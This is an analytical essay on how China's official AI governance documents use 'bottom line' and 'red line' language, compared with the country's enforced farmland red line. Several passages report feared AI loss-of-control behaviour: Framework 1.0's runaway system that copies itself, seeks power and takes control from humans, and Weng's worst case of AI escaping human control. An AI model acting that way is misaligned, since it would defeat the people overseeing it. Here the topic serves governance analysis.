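# Bottom lines and red lines in China's official documents on AI governance

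## What do "bottom line" and "red line" mean in Chinese policy, and who issues the AI documents?

Chinese officials often speak of holding a "bottom line" (*dixian*, 底线) when they discuss the risks of artificial intelligence. In Chinese political language, a bottom line is the minimum the state must preserve or the worst outcome it must avoid, and officials often invoke one without saying where it lies. A "red line" (*hongxian*, 红线) is a limit that nobody may cross. In the international debate on AI, the term refers more narrowly to a specific behaviour or use of AI that governments prohibit outright.

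Chinese and Western scientists have called for red lines of this kind at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and in September 2025 the signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on binding ones. China has published its own documents: the Global AI Governance Initiative (October 2023), the AI Safety Governance Framework (September 2024, revised in September 2025) and the Global AI Governance Action Plan (July 2025). Whether a Chinese bottom line amounts to a red line in the scientists' sense depends partly on its wording and partly on the standing of the document it appears in.

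In the dictionary, *dixian* (bottom line) means the lowest condition or limit that someone will accept, such as a negotiator's last price. Leng Tiexun, a Macao scholar, extends this definition in *“一國兩制”實踐中的底綫思維* (2017), an article on bottom-line thinking in the government of Hong Kong and Macao. Leng adds that whoever sets a bottom line stops tolerating conduct once it crosses that line, and may act against it. Citing the Party journal *Qiushi*, Leng writes that a bottom line in this sense is a red line that must not be crossed.

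Leng's main example comes from Xi Jinping's 2017 speech in Hong Kong. Xi listed three kinds of activity that touch the "bottom line" and called them all absolutely impermissible: endangering national sovereignty and security, challenging the central government's power and the authority of the Basic Law, and using Hong Kong to infiltrate or sabotage the mainland. An English speaker would call these prohibitions red lines. Zhang Dejiang, then head of the national legislature, used both terms in the same remarks that year, applying "bottom line" to the one-country principle in general and "red line" to advocacy of Hong Kong independence.

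The two terms differ in meaning when drafters use them side by side. The ministry draft *永久基本农田保护红线管理办法（征求意见稿）*, a set of rules on protecting the best farmland, opens with the aim of holding the farmland "red line" and the food security "bottom line". It defines the red line as the protection tasks and layout in the state's land-use plan, so an inspector can find it on a map. The bottom line is the outcome that the land is meant to secure. But leaders do not keep to this distinction. CSIS's *China's Food Security* records that Xi called food security itself a red line in December 2013.

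### A red line with a number

Farmland deserves a closer look, because here a Chinese red line has both a figure and an enforcer. The state undertakes to keep the country's farmland above 1.8 billion mu. A mu is one-fifteenth of a hectare, so the line stands at about 120 million hectares. A central economic commission under Xi's chairmanship insisted in July 2023 that the country must never breach it, according to Xinhua's *习近平主持召开中央财经委员会第二次会议强调*. At the end of 2024 China had nearly 1.94 billion mu, or 129 million hectares, as the natural resources minister said in Xinhua's *China firmly upholds red line for farmland protection* (2025). That leaves a margin of roughly 9 million hectares. (The line is a floor under a quantity, which by the dictionary ought to make it a bottom line. Officials call it red anyway.)

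In 2024 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an opinion on farmland, which Xinhua published. It includes a somewhat higher working target of 1.865 billion mu and gives provincial Party committees and governments overall responsibility for the farmland in their provinces. The central authorities assess them every year. Breaching the red line brings a "one-vote veto", meaning that this failure alone overrides the province's other achievements, and the officials responsible remain accountable for life. Provinces that fall short of their protection task must also pay compensation, and those that take on more than their share receive money.

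The national legislature has since put the duty into a statute. Xinhua's *China adopts new law to protect farmland* (2026) reports that the law was adopted on 28 August 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, and that superiors will review officials' records on farmland when they leave their posts. Anyone who has to build on farmland must supply replacement land of equal quantity and quality, according to China Daily's *China bolsters development of farmland* (2026). The April draft, which NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国耕地保护和质量提升法(草案)(二次审议稿)* (2026) reproduces, was more explicit about individual responsibility. Its Article 5 made the principal leaders of each province the "first responsible persons" for the province's farmland targets.

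There is some evidence that the farmland red line constrains local governments. In *耕地保护政策与地方政府土地出让行为*, a study of farmland protection and local land sales, Tang and Shao (2022) combined city statistics with satellite data and compared changes in places that the policy affected more with changes in places that it affected less (a difference-in-differences design). They found that the red line significantly reduced the amount of construction land that local governments sold and lowered their revenue, as one would expect if governments obeyed it.

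The farmland case suggests three tests for anything that officials or scientists call a "line":

1. Is the forbidden thing named?
2. Is there a threshold, so that an observer can tell whether someone has crossed it?
3. Who acts when someone does?

Farmland passes all three tests, but Xi's Hong Kong lines have mixed results. He named the forbidden activities, though broadly, and gave no threshold for "endangering" or "challenging". The lines do have enforcers. Leng points to two legislators-elect who used their oath-taking in October 2016 to promote independence. The legislature in Beijing issued an interpretation of the Basic Law, and Hong Kong's High Court removed them from their seats. A flat prohibition doesn't need a numerical threshold, since a single instance is enough to breach it, but it must be defined tightly enough for people to recognise an instance.

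A red line can also set a national minimum while allowing local changes. When the Ministry of Natural Resources and the Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs issued the final rules on the best farmland in 2025, officials of the Ministry of Natural Resources said the old system had been too rigid. The new rules let local authorities make some changes as long as the national total stays at 103 million hectares or more, according to Li (2025), in *Rules to balance farmland protections, food security*.

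### Bottom-line thinking

"Bottom-line thinking" (*dixian siwei*, 底线思维) differs from any particular bottom line, and the idea is easily lost in translation. Xi'an International Studies University's bilingual glossary entry *百个双语词汇98底线思维* (2021) translates it as "Preparing for Worst-Case Scenarios", which drops the word "line". The entry describes a habit of calculating risks and estimating the worst that could happen, and repeats Xi's formula of preparing for the bad while striving for the best result.

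Kong (2022), in *论毛泽东对底线思维的探索与思考*, traces bottom-line thinking to Mao Zedong's practice of making policy on the assumption that the worst would happen. In January 2019 Xi opened a seminar at the Central Party School for provincial and ministerial leaders on bottom-line thinking and the prevention of major risks. Three months later the propaganda department of SJTU's Party committee was distributing study notes on his speech, *二级中心组理论学习专项辅导材料* (2019), which suggests how widely such a phrase can spread.

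Leng insists that bottom-line thinking is an active method, in which a planner should know which line must not be crossed, what crossing it would look like and how to respond. The glossary's version is less demanding. An official can practise it by commissioning risk assessments and contingency plans, without forbidding anything. So a call for bottom-line thinking on AI is evidence of concern about bad outcomes, but weak evidence of a prohibition.

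In *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance*, Weng (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, tries to work out what the demanding version would mean for AI. The article is a scholar's interpretation and has no standing as policy. He uses the Chernobyl disaster as a metaphor for an extreme AI accident. He argues that ordinary risk management deals with how a risk unfolds and what harm results. He would add the particular nature of whatever causes the risk and the burden that the harm leaves to later generations.

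His "bottom-line design" includes a safety threshold, which he defines as the critical point in an AI system's development up to which people can still control its risks. He says developers should keep recalibrating the threshold from monitoring data and past incidents, and justify each change to outside reviewers. A static threshold, he argues, would either hold the technology back needlessly or stop protecting people once conditions changed.

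Weng wants designers to assume that the worst case, in which AI breaks out of human control, will happen. They would fit critical systems with a physical cut-off independent of the software. Models able to write code on their own would be classed as high-risk and audited monthly. Robots that can act physically would require a deposit proportional to the greatest damage they could do. If one region detected an extreme danger, the relevant functions of similar systems could be frozen worldwide.

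Weng's article is more concrete than most official language, but it is not a draft regulation and it leaves gaps under the three tests. It names the feared event but describes the threshold only as a concept, with no value, and that threshold moves. Weng gives regulators and developers duties within China but names no body with the power to freeze systems worldwide. Borrowing from the novel *The Three-Body Problem*, he also suggests that some people should live entirely apart from AI so that it cannot learn how they think.

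### *Anquan* and loss of control

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so the food security bottom line in the farmland rules and an AI safety bottom line are both *anquan* bottom lines. Weng's English abstract uses "safety" throughout, but the author note gives his field as national *anquan* policy, which can only be translated as "security". When an official speaks of an *anquan* bottom line for AI, the danger in mind may be a model that escapes its operators, or foreign influence, leaked data or unrest. Readers can tell which only from context, and sometimes the meanings are mixed. In his survey of work on technology slipping out of control, for example, Weng places Nick Bostrom's warning of an "intelligence explosion" beside a Chinese jurist's warning that ChatGPT could carry ideological infiltration into China.

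"Loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控) is no more settled. In the AI debate it usually means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual study from a security research centre at Tsinghua University, reports that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term for AI. Li Qiang, the military law scholar who wrote the study, defines control as lost under either of two conditions: an AI system does not operate in accordance with the objectives people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee and intervene in its operation.

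Because the two halves of the definition are joined by "or", a customer-service program that pursues the wrong goal would meet it even if an engineer could switch the program off. If "no loss of control" were a red line, ordinary faults would cross it every day. Under the same heading, Li also lists terrorists using AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In that case, the AI may be working exactly as its user intends, and the failure is in society's control over dangerous knowledge.

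Li looks to international law for a possible standard. It has two tests for a state's responsibility for armed groups. "Overall control" covers a state that helps to organise, coordinate or plan a group's military actions in addition to supporting the group. "Effective control" requires proof that the state gave direct orders for the particular acts. Li thinks both could apply to AI systems by analogy but does not choose between them, so he leaves open the level at which control counts as lost.

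### Which documents bind anyone

Strong wording in a document with little authority may commit the state to less than mild wording in a statute. The ranking below runs from the most to the least authoritative documents, but it is rough, particularly towards the bottom, where political weight and legal force no longer match.

| Kind of document | Issuer | Example | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
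| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Farmland protection law of 2026 | Everyone within its scope, once in force |
| Party and State Council documents | Central Party bodies and the cabinet, or their general offices | Farmland opinion of 2024 | Chiefly Party committees, governments and officials |
| Ministry rules | Ministries and regulators such as the Cyberspace Administration of China | Farmland measures of 2025 | Those whom the ministry regulates |
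| Technical committee guidance | Standards and expert committees | AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024 | Nobody, unless a law or regulator makes it compulsory |
| Diplomatic proposals | The Chinese government, to other states | The Initiative and the Action Plan | Nobody, unless states turn them into an agreement |
| Speeches | Leaders and diplomats | Xi's 2019 seminar address | Nobody in law, though officials take direction from them |

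The farmland red line shows how a phrase can gain authority. Xi warned about food security in a 2013 speech. The 2024 opinion was an instruction to officials that required the Ministry of Natural Resources to write detailed rules, which it did within about a year. By then, the Food Security Law, in force since June 2024, already provided for farmland red lines, as China Daily's *China adopts new law to safeguard food security* (2024) notes.

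Scholars' drafts are not part of the ranking. They can look official in English because their writers work at state institutions and use numbered articles. In August 2023, a research group under a project of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences produced a model AI law, which is not binding. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) rightly labels it an unofficial scholars' draft.

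### AI principles and norms before October 2023

Two documents from a state expert committee show how Chinese AI policy handled prohibitions before the government took its proposals abroad. The National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019) lists eight principles for "responsible AI", including fairness, privacy, shared responsibility, and safety and controllability. Under the first principle, developers and users should avoid misuse, and the committee forbids abuse and malicious use (禁止滥用、恶用). Neither *dixian* nor *hongxian* appears in the Chinese text. The closest term is "boundaries" (边界), which the committee asked for in the handling of personal information under the privacy principle. The committee also asked for continuing research into the potential risks of more advanced future AI, but did not say what should follow if that research found serious risks.

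Two years later the same committee issued ethical norms for AI, published in full in the Ministry of Science and Technology's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021). Article 8 does mention bottom-line thinking. It calls for 增强底线思维和风险意识, "strengthen bottom-line thinking and risk awareness", and for risk monitoring, assessment and early warning. This is the Party's planning phrase in its ordinary sense. It appears in the chapter on management, which covers those who make plans, policies and standards and carry out supervision, and it does not forbid any conduct. The term *hongxian* ("red line") is again absent.

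The prohibitions appear elsewhere in the norms and don't use the terms "bottom line" or "red line". Article 20 bans the use of AI for illegal activities and strictly forbids endangering national security, public safety and production safety, using the same Chinese word, *anquan*, for both "security" and "safety". Article 3 requires that people have the right to halt an AI system's operation at any time and that AI always remain under human control, a commitment much closer to the later debate on loss of control.

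By the three tests, the committee named some forbidden things, mostly in very broad terms, but set no thresholds and appointed no enforcer. According to a note in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation by the American research centre CSET, the text contains no method of enforcement and no punishment. Under Article 24, government departments, companies and universities "may" base more specific norms of their own on these.

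## Do China's proposals to other countries contain a bottom line or a red line?

China's two main proposals to other governments, the Initiative of October 2023 and the Action Plan of July 2025, mention neither a bottom line nor a red line in their Chinese or official English versions. A statement from the 2026 World AI Conference (WAIC), which China hosts in Shanghai each July, mentions a "safety bottom line" without explaining where it lies, and does not mention a red line.

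### The Initiative of 2023

The Initiative has a short preamble and eleven suggestions. The Foreign Ministry's Chinese text contains neither *dixian* (底线) nor *hongxian* (红线). Nor does it contain the ordinary verb for "forbid" (禁止), which the state expert committee applied to the abuse of AI in its 2019 principles. The character for "line" (线) occurs once, in a clause where China objects to drawing lines between countries by ideology.

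China's proposals come closest to a red line in a clause on human control. In the official English published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) states that organisations that research and develop AI should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). The Chinese is just as firm, since "always" (始终) allows no exceptions. But the clause is one item in a list of things developers should work on, after more accurate data and before systems that people can audit and trace. The Initiative also doesn't include the right to halt an AI system at any time, which the ethical norms of 2021 gave people.

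The same suggestion begins by calling on countries to promote a system for testing and assessing AI by risk level, manage AI by category and tier, and respond quickly. It calls this "agile governance" (敏捷治理), which usually means that regulators revise the rules as the technology changes. It doesn't specify the number of risk levels or what should happen to a system at the highest one.

China asks all countries, especially great powers (大国), to take a "prudent and responsible" attitude to the research, development and use of military AI. This request does not rule out any weapon or any use of one.

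The strongest verb in the Initiative is "oppose" (反对). It introduces four sentences, in which China opposes:

- exploiting an advantage in AI technology to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation, interfere in other countries' affairs and endanger their sovereignty
- drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive blocs to maliciously obstruct other countries' AI development
- using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to raise barriers to development and maliciously cut the global AI supply chain
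- stealing, altering, leaking or otherwise illegally collecting and using personal information.

The first three are mainly about what states do to one another. None of the four is about what an AI system might do on its own, which is the main concern of the scientists who have proposed red lines. The Initiative separately calls on countries to work together to prevent and fight the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal groups.

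The translation matters here. The official English omits "advantage" (优势) from the sentence on public opinion, so a complaint about powerful countries exploiting their lead becomes a complaint about anyone using AI this way. It also omits "maliciously" (恶意) both times. Under the Chinese wording, a government that stopped selling AI chips abroad could reply that it was protecting its own security and bore no malice. The English doesn't leave it that reply. (Another phrase, 社会安全, the safety or security of society, appears in the English as "social security", which to most readers means pensions.)

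The human-control clause only partly meets the three tests from the farmland case: a named prohibition, a threshold, and someone responsible for acting. It names something developers must avoid, which is AI that people don't control. But it sets no threshold for deciding when that has happened, and Chinese writers have no settled definition of losing control that could supply one. The duty falls on developers, and nobody else has the job of deciding whether they have complied, so they would be judging themselves.

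The sentence on public opinion is slightly more specific and enforceable. It names several acts, although it gives no test for distinguishing manipulation from ordinary persuasion or public diplomacy. Just before it, China asks those who provide AI products and services abroad to obey the host country's laws and accept its jurisdiction. A host country could therefore prosecute a foreign company under its own law, but it could do little against a foreign government beyond making a diplomatic protest.

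### The Action Plan of 2025

WAIC published the Action Plan on 26 July 2025. In *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), the American standards body ANSI noted that this was a few days after the White House released its own AI plan, and described the Chinese text as building on the Initiative. On 30 July China's representative to the United Nations sent the plan to the Secretary-General in a letter, evidently so that every member state would have a copy. The United Nations circulated the letter to the General Assembly, and its Spanish edition is titled *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (2025).

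The official English version of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, does not use the terms "red line" or "bottom line", and it does not repeat the sentence on human control. The same is true of the Chinese text released by Xinhua, which also does not use the words "oppose" or "forbid" and does not address military AI.

Instead, it lists "safety and controllability" (安全可控) as the fourth of six principles. This is much vaguer than the 2023 sentence, which made developers responsible for ensuring that humans are always in control. "Controllability" doesn't specify who should be in control, for how long, or who should ensure it. The Chinese preamble calls for the safety and controllability of AI's *development* (其发展), where the English has only "its safety". The Chinese wording could cover a government's control over how the industry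 grows as well as an operator's control over a model.

Thirteen points follow, most of them about spreading the technology: infrastructure, open-source software, data, energy, applications. Point 10, the one on safety, has six sentences.

The first asks for timely assessment of AI risks, targeted measures to prevent and respond to them, and a safety governance framework that has broad consensus (具有广泛共识). Such a framework can be only as strict as the more reluctant participants will accept.

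The second proposal contains most of the measures for managing risk. It calls for participants to explore management by category and tier, build a system for testing and evaluating risks, and develop mechanisms for sharing information about threats and for emergency response. In a tiered system, regulators put heavier duties on riskier AI. The proposal doesn't list the tiers or specify how serious an event must be to count as an emergency.

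The third sentence covers data protection, including the security of data that developers collect for training or produce when they generate a model. The fourth calls for more spending on research, standards for secure development, and AI that is safer, more transparent and easier to interpret. The fifth proposes exploring ways to make AI services traceable, to prevent misuse and abuse. With traceability, an investigator could work out after an incident which service was involved and who ran it. The sixth encourages open platforms for sharing good practice.

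Every clause of point 10 concerns procedure, so a government could carry them all out and still allow any AI system it liked. Enforcing a red line would require much of this procedure, though, because inspectors need tests to detect a breach and other countries have to hear about it before they can react. Point 12 adds platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety evaluations, which would also help. The Action Plan therefore contains no red lines, but it does include a fair amount of what a system of red lines would need.

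Its clauses do poorly on the three tests. The phrase "misuse and abuse" (误用、滥用) specifies no particular act, threshold or enforcer. The testing system could eventually supply thresholds if governments agreed on what a model must not be able to do, but the document doesn't call for such an agreement. Point 11 supports an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, both UN bodies. It calls for them to hold "meaningful discussions", which fall short of enforcement.

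### From 2023 to 2025

| Subject | Initiative (2023) | Action Plan (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom line or red line | Neither | Neither |
| Human control | Developers should ensure that AI always remains under it | Absent; "safety and controllability" is a principle |
| "Oppose" sentences | Four | None |
| Barriers between countries | China opposes exclusive blocs and malicious cuts to the supply chain | Countries should reduce and remove technology barriers |
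| Misuse | Prevent and fight misuse by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminals | Prevent misuse and abuse, with no culprits named |
| Risk testing | Promote a system with risk levels | Build a system; no mention of levels |
| Tiered management | Carry it out | Explore it |
| Emergencies | Respond quickly and effectively | Develop emergency response and share information on threats |
| Military AI | States should be prudent and responsible | Absent |
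| United Nations | Discuss a new institution to govern AI | Start the scientific panel and the global dialogue soon |

The 2025 proposal differs from the 2023 one most clearly in tone. It drops every sentence in which China objects to somebody's conduct, and it replaces the complaint about supply chains with a general wish for fewer barriers. It also omits the two firmest statements about dangerous AI, on human control and on military use. Its safety procedures are more detailed, particularly on emergencies and on recognising other countries' evaluations. But not all the verbs are stronger. Countries were to "carry out" tiered management in the 2023 proposal and only to "explore" (探索) it in the 2025 one.

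The Initiative and the Action Plan use the same Chinese word, 安全性, a form of *anquan*, at the head of the same list of four qualities. The ministry's English translations render it as "secure" in the Initiative and "safety" in the Action Plan. A reader of the English alone might therefore wrongly conclude that Beijing had moved from worrying about national security to worrying about dangerous models.

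China submitted the Initiative again, in Chinese, for a UN panel held on 17 November 2025, almost four months after the Action Plan, as UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025) shows. The absence of the sentence on human control from the Action Plan therefore doesn't mean that China withdrew it. China seems to treat the Action Plan as an addition to the Initiative, which would make it less surprising that the drafters didn't repeat everything.

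### The Shanghai Declaration and the texts of July 2026

A declaration at WAIC in July 2024 came between the two proposals. It has less standing than they do because the city of Shanghai released it, according to China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024). The official English text, Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), contains neither "red line" nor "bottom line". Checking the Chinese text would give stronger evidence, because translations can drop words, as the English version of the Initiative drops "maliciously".

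In substance, the declaration falls between the documents that came before and after it. It encourages countries to set up testing by risk level "in light of their national conditions". It gives people a narrower role than in 2023. It proposes using AI to guard against the risks of AI, with human decision-making and supervision as the basis, which covers the tools of governance but does not require all AI to stay under human control. One "oppose" clause remains, against "discriminatory and exclusive data training". The declaration is stronger than the Initiative on the manipulation of public opinion, which it resolves to "jointly combat".

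In July 2026 the conference produced a new action plan on AI cooperation and development. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, issued the plan with other government departments, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026). The plan is meant to carry out Xi's instruction that AI should be an international public good, according to Xinhua's Chinese announcement. Its eight actions cover data, computing power, open source, applications, training, standards, safety governance and AI for good.

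The Chinese text of the eight actions, which the Beijing News carried, does not contain *dixian*, *hongxian*, "oppose" or "risk" (风险). Action 7, on safety, reuses much of point 10 from the year before, including emergency response, the prevention of misuse and the open platforms, but omits testing and tiers. "Controllable and trustworthy" remains as an ethical principle under action 8. One would not expect prohibitions in a plan for sharing computing power and training engineers, so this absence is less significant than the absence from the Initiative.

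About an hour after the plan appeared, Chinese media published a Chair's Statement from the same conference that, unlike the plan, contains a bottom line. Point 7, in 凤凰网's *2026世界人工智能大会主席声明（全文）* (2026), calls on participants to 筑牢安全底线, roughly "build a solid safety bottom line", to guard against abuse and malicious use, and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. This repeats the 2023 sentence word for word. am730's *習近平世界人工智能大會發表主旨講話 「AI非某國獨奏應全球合作交響」* (2026) reports that Xi used the same phrases in his speech that day.

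The verb 筑牢 means to make a wall or a foundation firm, whereas a red line is something people cross or stay behind. Point 7 mentions this bottom line alongside laws, technical monitoring, early warning, emergency response and the exploration of tiered management. On the three tests, it does no better than the clauses of the Action Plan. It doesn't specify what lies below the line, how anyone would know that a system had fallen below it, or who would respond.

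The next two points are more specific about who should do what. They call on leading AI companies worldwide to fit their large models with the "necessary guardrails" (必要护栏) and ensure that they deploy frontier models safely. They also call for clear limits on what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) may decide, and for "boundaries" (边界) on the agents' behaviour. This comes close to the scientists' idea of a red line, but leaves others to define the boundaries. The term *hongxian* ("red line") does not appear in any of the fifteen points.

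Delegates and other guests from more than 100 countries and international organisations attended the conference, according to the English version in EIN Presswire's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). They did not necessarily endorse the bottom line, because the host issues a chair's statement on its own authority and needs nobody else's signature. This statement was online by 13:43 on 17 July, the first day of the four-day conference, so it is very unlikely to be a summary of the discussions.

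### Why the proposals contain no red lines

One explanation is that China wants as many governments as possible to support its proposals, and each prohibition gives some of them a reason to refuse. The Initiative favours consensus, gradual progress and "full respect" for differences in national policy. A commentary in China Daily (2025) places "aligning AI with development goals" at the centre of the Action Plan's six principles, and this is probably what a government with few AI companies would care about most. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai argue that global governance should grow as an open network of cooperation rather than become a closed set of rules that a few countries define. Someone with that view might well see a list of red lines as a closed set of this kind.

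This explanation fits the removal of the "oppose" sentences. The ones about exclusive blocs and coercive measures clearly apply to American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, although the Initiative names no country, and US allies would have found them hard to accept. The explanation is less convincing for the sentence on human control, which was also removed, because hardly any government would reject a proposal for saying that people should stay in control of AI.

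China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which is addressed to all countries, condemns interference, blocs and supply cuts by other states, as well as the theft of personal data. It uses strong language for these political and commercial disputes, but milder terms for dangerous systems. "Oppose" may be about as far as one government can go alone, since China can impose a ban on Chinese companies but not on other countries. It could still have proposed that all states agree to forbid something, and it did not.

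The other explanation is that Beijing prefers graded risk management on principle. The Initiative and the Action Plan both include risk-based testing and tiered management, and the AI Safety Governance Frameworks also grade risks. If officials expect the technology to change quickly, they may want rules they can tighten or loosen, and a fixed prohibition would make that harder. The Initiative uses the word "agile", and the Chair's Statement repeats both "agile" and "tiered", which suggests a preference for adjustable rules.

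A preference for grading AI by risk doesn't explain why China proposed no forbidden tier, since grading and prohibition are compatible. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI by risk and bans a short list of practices at the top, and China could have proposed a similar structure. The human-control sentence isn't graded either, because "always" applies to every system at every level. Chinese drafters have twice put that sentence next to tiered management without any sign that they saw a conflict.

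Both explanations may be partly right, and the published wording can't settle the matter. It shows which terms China presented to other governments, but not what the drafters considered and rejected, or whether anybody suggested a red line. The Chair's Statement does rule out the possibility that officials regard "bottom line" as a phrase for domestic use only.

Documents written for use inside China are a better test of whether Beijing prefers grading to prohibitions, because Beijing doesn't need them to win over foreign governments. If they contain firm prohibitions on AI, diplomacy is the more likely reason the proposals have none. If they also rely on grading alone, Beijing probably does prefer it.

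## How do the AI Safety Governance Frameworks of 2024 and 2025 use the bottom line?

The Chinese text of Framework 1.0 very probably mentions a "safety bottom line" that the official English version leaves out. Framework 2.0 adds a principle on preventing loss of control and a scale of five risk levels, but the main English accounts of the scale mention no level at which a system must be banned or shut down. A researcher, commenting on Framework 2.0 rather than quoting it, has written that it guards the "bottom line" of national security, social stability and humanity's survival.

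### Who wrote the Frameworks, and whom they bind

National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) writes many of China's technical standards for AI. It released Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024 in Guangzhou, at that year's China Cybersecurity Week, according to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). Sheehan and Singer, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) that the Standardization Administration formed the committee, but that it also works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online services and AI content.

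Framework 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025, at the same annual event. According to the CAC's announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT) organised the work, bringing together AI institutions, research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance. The CAC describes the framework as a technical document of TC260. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements.

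*AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, attributes the drafting to "the Chinese government". The CAC's description is more precise and gives the text less authority, since a technical document with the regulator's backing ranks well below a State Council decision.

Neither version is law. Mark (2024), in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, describes Framework 1.0 as non-binding guidance for developers, service providers and users. Qiu (2024), in *Governance framework promotes AI security*, reports that TC260 presented it as technical guidance. Sheehan and Singer say Framework 2.0 isn't binding either. They compare it to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the American standards agency NIST, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and rules much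 faster.

In January 2025, four months after Framework 1.0 came out, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to implement it. By October, some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect. The wording of the Frameworks therefore matters even though it is not yet binding, because later standards may adopt it.

Geopolitechs, a blog on Chinese technology policy, expects the CAC to keep its influence by updating the Framework every year. A third edition would then have been due in September 2026, but there is no clear evidence that one appeared. Two editions a year apart don't prove that the CAC has committed to annual updates.

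The opening paragraph of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) gives the document's purpose as implementing the Initiative and promoting consensus on AI safety. According to Sheehan and Singer, Framework 2.0 says that *version 1.0* was created to implement the Initiative. The new edition is thus linked to the Initiative indirectly, as an update of version 1.0.

TC260 also repeated one of the Initiative's complaints. It lists as a risk to AI systems that "certain countries" use unilateral coercive measures to "maliciously disrupt the global AI supply chain". The official translators kept "maliciously", which the Foreign Ministry's translators dropped from the Initiative.

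Framework 1.0 does not carry over the Initiative's firmest sentence, that AI must always remain under human control, into its principles. Its four principles concern tolerance combined with safety, agile governance, the joint use of technology and management, and international openness, and none of them mentions human control.

### The bottom line that the English leaves out

The first principle is titled "Be inclusive and prudent to ensure safety" in English. "Inclusive and prudent" (包容审慎) is a common formula in Chinese regulation, meaning that officials give a new industry room to grow and step in when problems appear. Under this heading, TC260 encourages innovation and says it will "make every effort to ensure AI safety". It also promises timely measures against risks that threaten national security, harm the public interest or infringe people's legitimate rights.

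The consultancy Asia Growth Partners, in its published translation of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, renders the promise to make every effort as "Strictly uphold security baselines", followed by the same three kinds of risk. Both versions translate the same Chinese sentence, so the Chinese must contain wording firmer than "every effort".

The most likely original is 严守安全底线, "strictly hold the safety bottom line", a stock phrase in official Chinese. The other word that could be translated as "baseline" is 基线, which Chinese cybersecurity engineers use for the minimum security settings of a computer system. But 严守 ("strictly hold" or "guard") goes naturally with 底线 and would be odd with 基线, and a general principle is an unlikely place to discuss computer settings. The word is therefore very probably 底线 (*dixian*), though only the Chinese text can confirm this, since a consultancy's translation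 is indirect evidence.

If this is right, readers of the official English get a weaker commitment. A regulator that promises "every effort" could try hard, fail to keep AI safe, and still have kept its word, whereas strictly holding a bottom line means some minimum of safety has to be maintained whatever else happens. Searching for "bottom line" wouldn't reveal the difference either, because the consultancy wrote "baselines".

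The translators may have softened the phrase for foreign readers or replaced a Chinese set phrase with plain English. We can't tell which from the wording, but the second explanation is more ordinary, and the heading already included a commitment to "ensure safety".

The principle begins with an inclusive attitude to AI, and the bottom line sets the limit of that tolerance. This is close to Leng's sense of the term.

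The principle still isn't a red line in the scientists' sense. National security, the public interest and people's rights are as broad as the categories in Xi's Hong Kong speech, and the principle sets no threshold for any of them. Xi at least called the conduct impermissible, whereas the response here is "timely measures", which could range from a phone call to a ban.

The bottom line covers national security, which comes first among the three interests, as well as safety from dangerous machines. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". TC260 used "AI Safety" in its English title, while Xinhua and Mark translated the same word as "security".

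The term "red line" does not appear in the official English of Framework 1.0's principles, catalogue of risks or technical measures. Asia Growth Partners advises managers of multinational companies to treat the text as a way to sort projects by risk, and says its practical value doesn't lie in "a single rigid blacklist of prohibited conduct".

Confirming whether Framework 2.0 keeps the phrase requires checking the Chinese text of its bilingual edition. Neither Sheehan and Singer nor Geopolitechs quotes a bottom line or a red line from it, but this is weak evidence that the phrase is absent, since the English version of the first edition left it out.

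### What Framework 1.0 already feared

Some of the most alarming passages in Framework 2.0 closely resemble passages in the first edition. The last risk TC260 lists in that 2024 edition is "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". The committee describes a system that acquires outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. Scientists have proposed red lines against some of this behaviour.

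TC260 classed this as an "ethical" risk. It comes after discrimination and after changes in traditional views of employment, fertility and education.

TC260 then set out technical measures for each group of risks, with two for the ethical group. The first is that developers should filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination. The second is that AI systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas should have efficient emergency controls. The 2024 framework therefore offered almost nothing against the worst case it named, a runaway system that copies itself. The first measure has nothing to do with such a system, and the second might help if the system were operating a power station but wouldn't cover an experimental model in a company's laboratory.

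TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It called for developers to select training data strictly and exclude sensitive data in these fields. It also called for better tracing of end use, so that someone could discover that a system was helping to make such weapons.

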